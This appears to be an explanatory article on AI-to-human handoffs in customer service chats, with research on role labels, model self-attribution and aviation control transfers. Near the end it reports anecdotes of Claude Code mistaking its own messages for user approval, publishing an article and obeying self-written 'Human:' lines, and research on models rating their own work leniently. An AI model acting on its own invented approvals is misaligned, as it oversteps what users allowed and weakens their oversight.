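# Handoffs between AI and human operators in a single conversation

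## How do an AI and a human come to share one conversation?

A mixed conversation is one continuous conversation in which an AI and at least one human operator both produce messages for the same person. The operator is an employee or professional on the organisation's side, such as a customer service worker or a doctor who answers patients' messages. The person on the other side usually sees one chat window or hears one phone line, and may not know how many parties are behind it. Today the AI is usually a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text and writes its own replies, whereas older chatbots picked from replies that staff had written in advance.

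Organisations began combining AI and human operators in one conversation because software answers routine questions cheaply and at any hour but handles unusual ones badly. Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023), in *More Than a Bot?*, use the term "hybrid service agent" for AI and employees who work as one unit behind a single interface, with the software handling common requests and employees handling the rest. That describes customer service well, but in medicine the AI often drafts a reply that the doctor then sends.

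### Three arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, AI-first service, the AI answers from the start and an operator comes in when the AI cannot continue. Any transfer of control over the conversation is a handoff. A handoff from the AI to the operator is a takeover, and one in the other direction is a handback. The event that triggers a takeover is an escalation, which can be a customer asking for a person, a software alarm going off, or an operator deciding to step in.

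Gnewuch and colleagues ran a field experiment on disclosing human involvement at a telecommunications company that had a basic version of this in February 2019. The company's chatbot matched each customer message to an "intent", such as wanting to cancel a contract. If the confidence score for the match was above 0.95, the chatbot sent the company's prepared reply for that intent. Otherwise, an employee got a notification and could confirm the chatbot's suggested reply, edit it or write a new one. The rule applied to each message separately, so an employee could handle one reply and the chatbot the next.

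Newer systems let a language model decide when to bring in a human. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Airbnb's system, in which a model decides on each turn whether to answer, ask a clarifying question, offer an action such as a cancellation, or send the person to human staff. Companies can also buy products that pass a conversation from an AI to an employee. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) lists some from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce.

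In drafting, the operator handles the conversation and the AI writes replies for them, called AI drafts. The operator can send a draft unchanged, edit it or discard it. A draft that is sent becomes a blended message, a single message to which both contributed, whether the operator rewrote half of it or only read it before sending.

Communication researchers treat drafting as a case of AI-mediated communication, in which an AI changes, extends or generates a person's messages on their behalf. *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* (2025) takes this definition from Hancock and colleagues, along with two of their dimensions. Magnitude is how much the AI changes a message, and autonomy is how far it can act without the sender's supervision. Drafting can be very high in magnitude and still low in autonomy, because the AI may write every word but nothing reaches the customer until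 the operator acts.

With supervised AI, the AI talks to the customer directly while an assigned human watches and can step in. Alibaba set up its Taobao marketplace this way in 2024, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, tested the results in an experiment with 647 workers. Software sorted incoming chats into standard problems that the AI could attempt and problems that needed a person from the start. Each standard chat was assigned to one worker, who could monitor it on a dedicated screen and remained responsible for getting it finished. That worker was also handling other chats alone, so Alibaba had software flag the chats that seemed likely to go wrong.

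In drafting, unlike in AI-first service, the human has the chat from the beginning and doesn't have to be fetched from a queue. In practice the two can overlap. The telecommunications company ran AI-first service, but its employees often had a suggested reply in front of them when they stepped in.

### How common each one is

Researchers and official bodies mostly count things related to mixed conversations, such as firms that use AI, doctors who use AI drafts, and calls that software completed by itself. The figures need careful interpretation because most don't count mixed conversations directly.

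In the telecommunications company's AI-first service, employees joined 60.8% of chats. The average chat held 6.06 chatbot messages and 1.02 employee messages, or an average of fewer than two employee messages in each chat that had any. At Airbnb, where the assistant is the first line of support for millions of conversations a month, a test in March 2026 found a human handoff rate of 8.6% with the old version of the system and 8.2% with the new one. These are the company's own figures for 2,674 users, and Zhao and colleagues do not say whether the rate is a share of people, conversations or turns.

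The 61% and 8% figures measure different things. The older figure includes every chat in which an employee confirmed even one suggested reply, while Airbnb's refers to handoffs to human staff. The two companies' customers also bring different problems. The technology improved enormously over the seven years between the figures, but the gap between them doesn't measure that progress.

The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, added a conversational chatbot to its phone line that answers 74 common questions. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), automation of all kinds handled almost 2.9 million calls a month in the 2025 fiscal year, up from about 300,000 the year before. Some of that increase may be due to a counting error, because until April 2025 the agency counted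 responses by its phone menu instead of calls. AARP, an American organisation for older people, gives a lower figure for September 2025 of 1.6 million out of roughly 5.1 million calls, or a little under a third. Software probably handled most of these calls to the end, without an employee. Neither source counts the mixed conversations, in which a caller talks to the bot, says "agent" and gets a person.

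There is better data on drafting, at least in American medicine. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 19% of physicians said they use AI to draft replies to messages on patient portals, the secure websites where patients write to their doctors, up from 9% in 2024. The survey ran in January and February 2026, and 1,342 physicians answered this question. However, it measures how many doctors use AI for drafting, so a doctor who tries it twice a month counts the same as one who uses it for every reply.

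The use of supervised AI is the hardest to estimate. The best figure comes from Alibaba, where chats that the AI was allowed to attempt made up less than 10% of the total in August 2024. Even a small share is a lot of conversations on a platform where staff handle up to a million chats a day during big sales. The figure is also old, and Alibaba extended the system to all its service workers the day after the experiment ended.

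National statistics can at least set a ceiling on how many firms are involved. The US Census Bureau now asks businesses about their use of AI in 15 functions, including customer service (Grundy, Breaux and Khatiwoda, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of US firms used AI in at least one function between November 2025 and January 2026. The three most common functions were sales and marketing (52% of those firms), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Customer service is not among them, so at most 41% of AI-using firms, or about 7% of all firms, used AI for it. The share of conversations involving AI could be far higher, because big firms use AI much more than small ones and deal with many more customers. The paper also finds that 66% of AI-using firms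 use it only to augment tasks. That sounds more like drafting than talking to customers, but the figure covers every kind of work.

### One conversation in eight messages

A single conversation can pass through all three arrangements in a few minutes. Take an invented exchange between a phone company and a customer:

1. The customer asks why the phone bill rose by €18 a month for three months.
2. The AI, on its own, replies that a discount ended.
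3. The customer says the company promised the discount until December.
4. An operator takes over and sends an apology that the AI drafted, unchanged.
5. The operator edits another AI draft, changing the refund from €18 to €54.
6. The operator writes, unaided, that the money will arrive by Friday.
7. Control returns to the AI, and the customer asks it to confirm the date.
8. The AI answers.

The conversation begins as AI-first service. The customer's objection in message 3 leads to an escalation, and the operator takes over just before message 4. Messages 4 and 5 are drafting, in which the AI writes a reply and the operator reviews it. The AI's draft of message 5 refunded one month, but the operator saw that the customer had overpaid for three. The operator hands the conversation back to the AI after message 6. Messages 7 and 8 are supervised AI if the operator keeps the chat open and can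 still step in. If the operator closes the chat and moves on, the AI is working alone again.

The customer may not notice any of this. An upfront notice is a statement at the start of the conversation that an AI, a human or both may take part. A step-in notice is a statement at the moment of a handoff that the speaker is changing; here one could appear before message 4 and another before message 7. Without these notices, the customer might write message 7 to an operator who has already left. This is an example of mode confusion, a mistaken belief about which party, or which machine setting, is in control. Operators can make the same mistake, for instance by assuming that the AI is still answering when it has stopped.

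After the chat, the company may need to know where the €54 came from. It can find out if it kept a provenance record, which shows who drafted, changed, approved and sent each message.

### Who composed it, who sent it, who controls what comes next, who answers for it

The sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) showed that the word "speaker" covers several roles. In "Footing", an essay in *Forms of Talk*, he separated the animator, who physically produces the words, from the author, who chose the sentiments and the wording, and from the principal, whose position the words establish and who is committed to them. Usually all three are the same person. Goffman's exceptions include someone who reads a deposition aloud, and an interpreter who translates a speech that a third person wrote for the politician giving it. Goodwin (2004), in *Participation*, uses a similar case in which a press secretary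 reads out what a speech writer wrote, and the head of state is responsible for it.

Customer service split these roles before language models. In 2019, the telecommunications company's chatbot sent lines the company had prepared. Taobao's human workers followed decision trees with predefined responses, so they often typed words someone else had written.

Goffman's scheme needs two adjustments for a chat. His animator is a body that makes sounds, and text on a screen has none, so the nearest equivalent is whoever causes the message to go out. The scheme also starts from a single utterance and has no place for the party that controls what happens next: whether to answer again, issue a refund, or bring in someone else. In a mixed conversation that has to be a role of its own. Applied to the company's side of the phone bill example, the four roles come out like this:

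| Message | Composed the words | Sent them | Controls what happens next | Answers for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (discount ended) | AI | AI | AI | Company |
| 4 (apology) | AI | Operator | Operator | Company, perhaps also the operator |
| 5 (€54 refund) | AI and operator | Operator | Operator | Company, perhaps also the operator |
| 6 (money by Friday) | Operator | Operator | Operator | Company, perhaps also the operator |
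| 8 (reply about the date) | AI | AI | AI, unless a supervising operator steps in | Company |

The last column is the least settled. Goffman's principal often speaks as a member of some group and says "we", as an operator does when writing "we are sorry". Teachers are in the same position when they send parents a message that an AI helped to write. The teacher speaks for the school, as *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) puts it, and is accountable for the assessment in the message. It is reasonable to start by holding the company responsible for its own chat, but it is harder to say how much of the responsibility also falls on the operator who pressed send.

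Composition is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. In message 5 the AI wrote nearly all the words and the operator changed one number, but that number is the whole point of the message. In message 4 the AI and the operator each filled half of the role Goffman calls the author. The AI chose the wording of the apology, and the operator, by sending it, decided that the company should apologise. People's own sense of authorship is no clearer. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* reports a finding by Draxler and colleagues that writers feel little ownership of AI-generated text but still declare themselves its authors.

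The date in message 8 came from the operator, so the AI could write either that a colleague promised the money by Friday or that the money will arrive by Friday. With the first wording, the AI reports someone else's commitment, while with the second it makes the commitment again in the company's name, possibly without having checked anything. Goffman would call this difference a change of footing.

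Control can also be split, even within the software. At Airbnb, a large model decides whether to escalate, while a smaller model writes the reply and cannot start an escalation. Supervised AI divides control between the party that acts and the party that can interrupt. On Taobao, the AI chose each reply, but the assigned worker could take over the chat at any moment, provided the worker was watching or the alarm went off.

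## How does control pass from one to the other?

During a handoff, both parties might answer the customer, or neither might, so exactly one party should be responsible for the next reply at any moment. An operator who sends a draft written by the AI is responsible for that reply.

A conversation that follows this rule works as a small state machine, which means that it is always in one of a few states and only certain events move it to another. Four states are enough for a mixed conversation:

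| State | Who owns the next reply | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| AI answering | AI | An escalation, or the end of the chat |
| Waiting for an operator | AI, but only for holding messages and simple questions | An operator accepts, or the wait runs out |
| Operator answering | Operator, with or without AI drafts | A handback, or the end of the chat |
| Idle | A default party that the company chose in advance | The customer writes again |

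In supervised AI, the assigned operator can skip the waiting state and go straight from watching to answering.

A business can connect several apps to one Facebook page, such as a chatbot and an inbox where employees type, so Messenger has commands for transferring control of a conversation between them. Meta's developer guide *Conversation Routing* calls the app responsible for responding the "thread owner". The owner can pass the conversation to another app or release it, which leaves the conversation idle. Another app can also take the conversation without the owner's agreement if the business allows it. Meta's example is an employee who sees a marketing bot sending invalid answers and steps in.

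An app can also request control of a conversation, and the current owner decides whether to grant it. According to Meta's *Conversation Control APIs*, requesting control works only for businesses that haven't turned on conversation routing, while taking control works only for those that have. Ownership ends after 24 hours without activity, though the owner can extend it to as long as seven days.

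### A takeover, step by step

In the phone bill example, something has to trigger the takeover once the customer objects that the company promised the discount until December. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, has two kinds of trigger. An explicit trigger is a topic that the company has marked in advance as needing a person. An implicit trigger comes from the conversation, as when the customer types "talk to agent" or the software can't match a question to any topic.

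Intercom's *Manage Fin AI Agent's escalation guidance and rules* lists three things that trigger a transfer to a human by default in Fin, the company's customer service AI agent: a clear request for a human, strong frustration, and a customer stuck in a loop. Fin often offers a transfer before making one, for instance when the customer has repeated the same thing across three turns. The customer with the phone bill, who objected once, politely, and didn't ask for a human, might set off none of these triggers. A company that wants people to handle disputed promises has to write a rule for those cases.

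The transfer can start as soon as it is triggered or wait until a condition is met. Salesforce's *The Art of the Handoff* describes both designs for the company's phone agent. By default, a request for a human starts the transfer at once, so the AI can't collect any information first. A company using the agent can instead allow escalation only after the caller has given an email address, or after the AI has opened a case. The second design saves the operator time, but if an email address is required, a caller who can't or won't give one may never reach a human.

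Next, the software has to choose an operator. Copilot Studio passes on the customer's language and last topic so that the receiving system can find a suitable person. In Intercom, escalation rules determine whether to transfer a conversation, and a separate workflow determines where it goes. That workflow can send escalated customers on a free plan to an online community instead of an employee.

If every suitable operator is busy, the customer joins a queue. PYMNTS reports in *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) that a California law will give large businesses 15 minutes to connect the customer or book a callback. While the customer waits, the AI can ask which months the dispute is about.

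The software passes on the information it has about the case. An operator then accepts the chat, and ownership should move at that moment, before the operator has typed anything. The operator's first message has to address whatever the customer last wrote. After that, the operator either closes the conversation or hands it back to the AI.

### Two replies, no reply and messages caught in the switch

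When a business hasn't set up routing on Messenger, every connected app receives each customer message and can answer it, so a customer may get two replies. Meta tells these businesses to coordinate the replies themselves.

Double replies can also happen in a system with a single owner. Suppose the AI starts writing an answer, and an operator accepts the chat two seconds later. If the software checked ownership only when the AI started, the AI's answer will still go out, perhaps just after the operator's reply. The software should check again before sending. It can do this by numbering each change of owner and blocking any message that carries an old number.

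Customers also keep typing during the switch. Messenger's "standby" channel lets apps without control read incoming messages, and Meta's *Handover Protocol* recommends using it so that the next owner knows the whole conversation. However, an app may answer a message it was only supposed to read. Meta's *messaging_handovers Webhook Event Reference* therefore tells developers whose app takes over from Meta's AI agent to start responding when the transfer notice arrives and not to treat standby messages as a cue. The new owner then has to check for messages the customer sent just before the transfer, which would otherwise go unanswered.

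A handoff can also stall when the AI offers a transfer but the software behind it doesn't act on the customer's answer. Orbe, a developer working with Salesforce's Agentforce, described a case on the company's Trailhead forum. The AI said it would transfer the customer and asked if that was all right. The customer answered "yes", and nothing happened. The transfer worked only when the customer typed "escalate". The person who replied to Orbe thought the transfer rule was probably triggered by explicit keywords.

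By default, an agent that a company builds in Copilot Studio has no step for transferring the conversation to a human. Until a developer adds one, a customer who asks for a human gets a simple message instead.

UnofficialSF's *Announcing Live AI Agent Monitoring for Supervisors* describes a "Transfer to Rep" button for supervisors in Salesforce. Pressing it removes the AI from the conversation and starts the search for an employee. Until that search succeeds, nobody answers the customer unless the company has set up automatic messages. Keeping the AI as the conversation's owner during the wait would let it continue to answer.

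Intercom's AI agent, Fin, can consult an employee without transferring the conversation. It shows the employee a draft, waits for a response and then sends the final reply. The business using Fin chooses what happens if nobody responds. Fin can wait indefinitely (leaving the customer without a reply), hand the conversation to another person or team, or send its latest draft and carry on. Sending the draft is an odd choice when low confidence triggered the review, because the customer still gets the doubtful answer after a delay.

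### What the operator receives

| System | What passes to the next party |
|---|---|
| Messenger (Meta) | A free-text note; from Meta's AI agent, sometimes a reason such as "human requested" or "purchase intent" |
| Copilot Studio (Microsoft) | The full history, the topics and phrases the customer used, variables such as store location, and an optional private message |
| Fin (Intercom's *Escalate to a human*) | By default an AI summary as an internal note in a new conversation, plus up to 10,000 characters of optional background |
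| Salesforce (Salesforce) | An AI summary of the conversation so far, if the company has added the feature |

Each of these can lose information. Copilot Studio merges the variables from all the topics a customer went through, and when variables have similar names, it keeps only the most recent. If a customer mentions the store where they bought a phone and then the store where they want to return it, the operator could receive only the second.

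Summaries carry a different risk, because the AI writing the summary may have misunderstood the customer. If it mistook the objection about December for a question about when the discount ended, the summary may repeat that mistake and give the operator a short, fluent but wrong account. A full transcript lets the operator catch the error, but the customer has to wait while the operator reads it.

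None of these systems can establish that the operator has understood the case. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* points out that a person can find an explanation clear without understanding it, and proposes "tested handover" as a design pattern. In a chat, the customer can test the operator's understanding. An operator who opens with "You were promised the discount until December, and you've paid €18 too much for three months. Is that right?" gives the customer a chance to correct the account before any money moves. Opening with "How can I help?" doesn't test the operator's understanding, and it makes the customer start again.

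### When should the AI hand over?

A simple rule compares the cost of a mistake with the cost of a person. Let *p* be the probability that the AI's reply is right, *L* the cost of a wrong reply and *h* the cost of a human reply. If the AI answers, errors cost (1−*p*)*L* on average. If a human answers, the cost is *h*. The AI should therefore hand over when

(1−*p*)*L* > *h*, or equivalently when *p* < 1 − *h*/*L*.

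If a wrong reply costs €20 and a human reply costs €3, the AI should answer when *p*, the probability that its reply is correct, is above 1 − 3/20 = 0.85. At *p* = 0.80, an AI reply has an expected error cost of €4, so a human reply is cheaper. At *p* = 0.90, the expected cost is €2, so the AI should answer.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If *h* rises to €5 on a busy evening, the threshold falls to 0.75. If instead a wrong reply would cost €200, the threshold rises to 0.985. If the telecommunications company's score had been a true probability, its cut-off of 0.95 would have suited errors that cost 20 times as much as a human reply.

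The formula assumes that human operators are always right. If they are wrong with probability *q*, the threshold drops to 1 − *q* − *h*/*L*. With the original costs and operators who are wrong 5% of the time, the threshold is 0.80.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody observes *p*. The software has only a confidence score, and the rule works only if that score is calibrated, meaning that replies scored 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. If they are right only 80% of the time, the AI keeps conversations that cost €4 in errors when handing them to a human would have cost €3. If the score is consistently too high or too low, a company can correct for this by checking old conversations and moving the threshold.

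Moving the handoff threshold can't correct a score that is most inflated when the AI is wrong, which may happen when a model grades its own work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to write fixes for software bugs and rate whether the fixes were correct. When a model saw its fix in a fresh conversation, as text from the user, it rated a working fix higher than a faulty one 99% of the time. When it wrote and rated the fix in the same turn, the figure fell to 89%. The ratings of faulty fixes rose more than those of working ones, so moving the threshold wouldn't restore the lost accuracy. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help either.

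The study used programming tasks, so its percentages can't be assumed to hold for questions about phone bills. But it suggests an easy precaution, which is to have the model produce the confidence score in a separate conversation where the draft doesn't appear as its own.

The rule also fails when a customer gets frustrated, because the formula treats every message as a fresh start. Suppose the AI has *p* = 0.88 and answers because the expected error cost of €2.40 is below €3. The answer is wrong, and the customer asks again, more annoyed. A second wrong answer might lose the company the customer, so *L* has risen, perhaps to €30. At the same *p*, the expected cost is €3.60, and a human should take over. The value of *p* has probably fallen too, because the failure is evidence that the AI can't solve this problem. Software that keeps *L* and *p* fixed would keep answering instead of handing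 over.

Intercom's defaults only partly address this. Fin may first try to solve an angry customer's problem itself, and Intercom warns that escalating too early makes Fin less effective. It also observes that most customers accept a transfer when Fin offers one, even if Fin could have solved the problem. Such transfers cost the business money, but Intercom isn't a neutral judge of them, because it bills for conversations that Fin resolves and doesn't count a conversation as resolved by Fin if an employee takes over. Finding out whether an early takeover leaves customers better off requires experiments.

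### Handing the conversation back

The product guides cover handback in less detail, though it can fail in the same ways. On Messenger, an operator's app can return a conversation to the chatbot by passing it or releasing it. Passing sends the chatbot a notice to continue, with an optional note, while releasing sends nothing and suits a conversation that needs no further action. After the operator has promised a €54 refund by Friday, the customer may well have another question, so passing with a note about the refund is the better choice.

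Some setups depend on the operator remembering to hand control back to the chatbot. *How to Apply Thread Handover Control in Facebook Messenger*, a guide from the chatbot company WOZTELL, warns that the chatbot is disabled once an employee has the conversation and stays off until the employee moves the thread to "Done". If the employee forgets, the customer is left writing to a chatbot that can't answer. In the design described in Microsoft's *Handing Over to Live Agents Without Losing Control*, Copilot Studio keeps managing the chat channel throughout, while the operator works in a separate customer service system.

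The AI also needs a record of what happened while the operator was in charge. A language model keeps no memory between replies, so the company's software sends it the conversation again each time, as one long text with a role label on each message. The usual labels are "system" for the company's instructions, "user" for the customer and "assistant" for the AI.

This scheme has no label for a human colleague, so the software has to put the operator's messages 4 to 6 under one of the three existing labels. "Assistant" is the easy choice, because both the AI and the operator speak for the company. The model then receives a transcript in which it appears to have apologised, granted €54 and promised the money by Friday. When the customer asks about the date in message 7, the model may write "As I said, it will arrive by Friday", although it has never checked a payment. It might also infer from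 the €54 refund that it is allowed to grant refunds.

Storing the messages under "user" would be worse in some ways, because the customer would seem to have written the promise, and the model might treat a real commitment by the company as something the customer made up.

### Does a model know which words are its own?

The choice of label would matter less if models could reliably tell when someone else wrote a message in their turn. Researchers have tested this ability in several ways since late 2025.

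Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, gave 25 open-weight models the same text three times, labelled in turn as an assistant, user and system message. In 13 models, the internal representation of the text distinguished the assistant version from the other two. Seven of those also answered "you" (meaning the model) when asked who wrote the assistant version. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the seven, gave that answer with a probability of 0.77 for the assistant version and at most 0.07 for the others. These answers followed the label rather than the true author, since the model need not have written the text.

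The researchers then edited the internal states of six of the seven models to remove the difference that the label made. The models stopped claiming the assistant messages as their own. The edits also changed how the models behaved in a guessing game where they were never asked who wrote anything. In the game, the writer of one message said they had chosen the secret number, and the model had to act as the chooser or the guesser depending on whose message it was. A handback resembles this game, so if an operator's "I'll refund you" carries the assistant label, a model of this kind is likely to act as if it had made the promise. The other 12 models showed neither the internal mark nor the recognition, so the effect of the label will depend on the model a company uses.

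Other experiments show that models can sometimes recognize text they didn't write, even when it's labelled as theirs. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but used a prefill, text that someone else puts in the model's own turn, to make the reply a random word. When asked afterwards whether they had intended the word, the models typically said it was an accident. The researchers then inserted a representation of the same word into the model's internal state from before the prefill. The models now often said they had intended the word, and in some cases invented a reason for it. Inserting the representation after the prefill didn't have this effect. The models therefore based their judgement at least partly on what they had been about to write.

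A model can easily disown a random word, but an operator's apology is something a customer service AI might have written itself. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested more plausible text in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They took questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as indie games or blockbusters, and inserted an answer or reasoning for the opposite choice. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on the method, and raised no false alarms. With the most helpful prompting, it identified 95% of inserted reasoning.

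The same study replaced whole assistant turns in ordinary conversations, which is closer to a handback. The best of 14 models, Claude Opus 4.6, rated a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. But when the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned that anything was wrong. A customer service AI is also just continuing the conversation, because nobody asks it who wrote the earlier messages.

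A model can also depart from inserted text without saying so. When the researchers planted a complete earlier answer, Opus 4.5 went back to its own preference in 28% of trials without identifying the answer as someone else's. Preferences about games are very different from refund decisions, but the result raises the possibility that an AI could return to its original position, that the discount had ended, after an operator had conceded the point.

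Style was a major clue for the models that did notice, but it can mislead when messages are blended. Message 6 might look to the AI like someone else's writing, while message 4, the unedited draft, would look like its own even though the operator chose to send it.

A model can react to unfamiliar text in its own turn without giving the company a usable signal that it has noticed. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, compared how certain five models were about the next word when reading their own answers and each other's. Every model was more certain after its own text. Models could also say, when asked, that a response was a prefill, but this relied on a different internal mechanism.

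An AI that reviews an operator's message under its own label may be about as critical of it as of anyone else's. Khullar and colleagues found that models rated their own work leniently, but this leniency was much weaker, or absent, when a human or another model had written the text in the assistant's turn. A bigger danger than leniency is that nothing prompts the AI to review the operator's message.

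Models can also mix up who said what even when every label starts out correct. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer describes asking Anthropic's coding tool to find typos in a draft article. Claude found five, wrote that they were all intentional, told itself to deploy the article, and published it. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude answered, "Ha, no that was your message!" Young reported on the forum LessWrong in April 2026 that Claude Code, while monitoring training runs, sometimes wrote itself messages beginning with "Human:" and then obeyed them.

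It is unclear why a model sometimes mistakes its own messages for the user's. Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, at first blamed the software around the model for labelling the model's internal messages as the user's. Readers then reported similar behaviour with other interfaces and other companies' models, often in very long conversations. These reports are anecdotes from programmers and don't show how often the fault occurs. In one of them, Claude asked itself whether to save its progress and took its own question as the user's approval. The equivalent in customer service would be an AI that suggests a refund and then treats its own suggestion as an operator's permission.

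A company can guard against much of this by keeping the operator's words out of the AI's own turn. At the handback, the software can add a system message stating that a human colleague wrote messages 4 to 6, approved a €54 refund and expects the money to arrive by Friday. A short tag inside the assistant's turn may not be enough, because Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written something had little effect on its ratings, while the position of the text in the conversation had a large effect. Their experiment measured ratings, so a test with real handbacks might give different results.

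Permissions are safer stored outside the transcript. If the payment system records the operator's approval, the AI can't create an approval by misreading who said what. The AI should also check the date in message 8 against the payment system before it confirms anything.

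## What do aircraft, cars and hospitals teach about changing hands?

Researchers have studied what goes wrong when pilots, drivers and doctors hand over control, but not all of their findings apply to a conversation shared by an AI and a human operator. A customer service operator usually has more time than a driver but may be handling several chats at once, and the customer is a third party who can't see who is in control.

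### People who only watch

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of humans supervising machines. It deals mainly with industrial plants, where designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must then watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced worker who has spent a long time only watching may handle the controls like a beginner. Yet a takeover usually happens because something unusual has gone wrong, so it demands more skill than normal work. Bainbridge noted a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants relied on skills they had learned as manual operators, and that their successors would never acquire those skills.

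An operator's attention fails even sooner. Vigilance experiments had shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. An alarm has to monitor the display instead, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm breaks. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

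A person who steps in also needs time to understand the situation. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to act at once works from minimal information. Researchers now call this loss of skill and awareness the out-of-the-loop problem.

AI-first service creates similar conditions, because operators get mostly disputes and exceptions. A new employee who never answers simple questions about discounts has little chance to learn how discounts work before dealing with an angry customer. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, but expected some managers to find the idea laughable. A customer service company can do this much more easily by sending some routine chats to people. Ten practice replies a shift would cost €30, at the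 €3 per human reply used in the earlier handoff example.

The half-hour limit applies less well to chat. Taobao's supervising workers had other chats to handle, so they were more likely to miss a problem because they were busy than because they were bored. An alarm helps in both cases, and Alibaba has tried this part of Bainbridge's advice in real conversations. The claims about fading skill are still only an analogy when applied to chat.

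Bainbridge also advised that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. This advice is hard to follow with language models because a wrong answer about a discount can be as fluent and polite as a right one, so an operator who glances at the chat sees nothing unusual.

### The same action in two modes

A mode is a setting that determines how a machine responds to what a person does. With caps lock on, for example, the "a" key types "A". *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, defines a mode error as doing something that would be right in one mode while the device is in another. The chapter treats this as a joint failure of human and machine, because it happens only when the person loses track of the mode and the machine responds differently to the same input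 in each mode. The person's mistaken belief about which mode the device is in, which leads to the error, is called mode confusion.

Sarter and Woods (1993) studied the problem among airline pilots in a paper titled "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?" Cockpit automation offers many modes for different circumstances. Pilots have to learn and keep track of each one, which is especially demanding when the automation can change modes by itself.

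On 11 February 1991, an Interflug Airbus A310 with 109 people on board was approaching Moscow when the crew had to break off the landing and climb away (a go-around). The autopilot flew the climb. According to the French accident investigation bureau, BEA, the pilot thought the nose was rising too far and pushed the control column forward to lower it.

On many airliners, a push like that would have switched the autopilot off. On this one, a push worked at greater heights, but below 1,500 feet in go-around mode the autopilot stayed on however hard the pilot pushed, and it countered the push. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes this design in a letter about a later accident (NTSB, 1994).

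The autopilot could work against the pilot because the tail has two movable parts. The control column moves the elevator, a flap at the back of the tail. The autopilot could also tilt the whole horizontal stabilizer, the larger surface to which the elevator is attached. As the pilot pushed the nose down with the elevator, the autopilot tilted the stabilizer, eventually to about 12 degrees, to bring the nose back up. The stabilizer moved almost silently, and no warning alerted the crew. The NTSB concluded that the pilots apparently didn't realise they were resisting the autopilot.

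Once the aircraft climbed past the height limit, the pilot's pressure on the column did disconnect the autopilot. The pilot now had manual control, but the stabilizer was set for a steep climb and the engines, at high power, were pushing the nose up further. The elevator was too weak to overcome both. The aircraft pitched up, lost speed and fell three times. The BEA counts three stalls, while the NTSB describes near-stalls. The pilot recovered by reducing engine power, and nobody was hurt.

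In April 1994, the crew of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya in Japan also pushed against an autopilot in go-around mode. That aircraft crashed, killing 264 people. The pilots' manual already included an instruction not to override the autopilot, so both agencies asked for changes to the aircraft as well as better training or information for crews. The NTSB wanted the autopilot to disconnect at any height and in any mode after a specified input from the pilot, and wanted the aircraft to alert the crew whenever the stabilizer moved. BEA recommended studying how to give the pilot priority over the automation in all circumstances, by disconnecting it or by warning the crew of the conflict.

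A chat can produce a slower version of the same conflict. Suppose an operator types "We'll refund €54" without pressing the takeover button, so the AI still controls the next reply. According to its instructions, the discount has ended, so it tells the customer that no refund is due. The operator repeats the promise, and the AI contradicts it again. The NTSB's first remedy suggests that any message from an operator to the customer should stop the AI's replies, whatever mode the software is in.

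An operator who takes over from an AI may inherit changes that it started but that don't appear in the chat, such as cancelling a contract or closing a complaint, just as the Interflug pilot inherited the stabilizer setting. As a second precaution, the operator should see these changes on the screen before writing anything. Both precautions are based on analogies, and most chats are more forgiving than an aircraft because the operator can pause to find out what is happening.

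### Three sentences to transfer the controls

In a training aircraft, the instructor and the learner each have a set of controls, so both may steer or neither may. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, recommends a spoken exchange in its flying handbook. When the instructor hands over, it goes like this:

1. The instructor says, "You have the flight controls."
2. The learner answers, "I have the flight controls."
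3. The instructor confirms, "You have the flight controls."

The first sentence prevents a silent transfer, in which the instructor lets go and the learner doesn't notice. The second confirms that the learner heard the offer, and the instructor keeps flying until it comes. The third confirms that the instructor heard the answer. Without it, the learner couldn't be sure that the instructor had stopped steering. The pilots also look to check that the right person has the controls, because they could say all the right words while nobody's hands are on them.

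*You have the flight controls*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, adds that both pilots should know who is not supposed to be in control. A US Navy training text, *Assuming Control Of The Aircraft*, requires pilots to say "controls" and forbids "it", because pilots who have never flown together need to use the same words.

In August 1991, the captain of an Airbus A320 broke off a landing in Sydney because another aircraft might not stop before the point where their runways crossed. The airline's procedure for taking control was to say "taking over" or "I've got it", but the captain said "Going around", which named the manoeuvre but not who would fly it. *A320 Attitude Control Input and DC-10 Autobrake System Anomalies* (Ladkin, 1996) includes extracts from the official Australian report on the incident.

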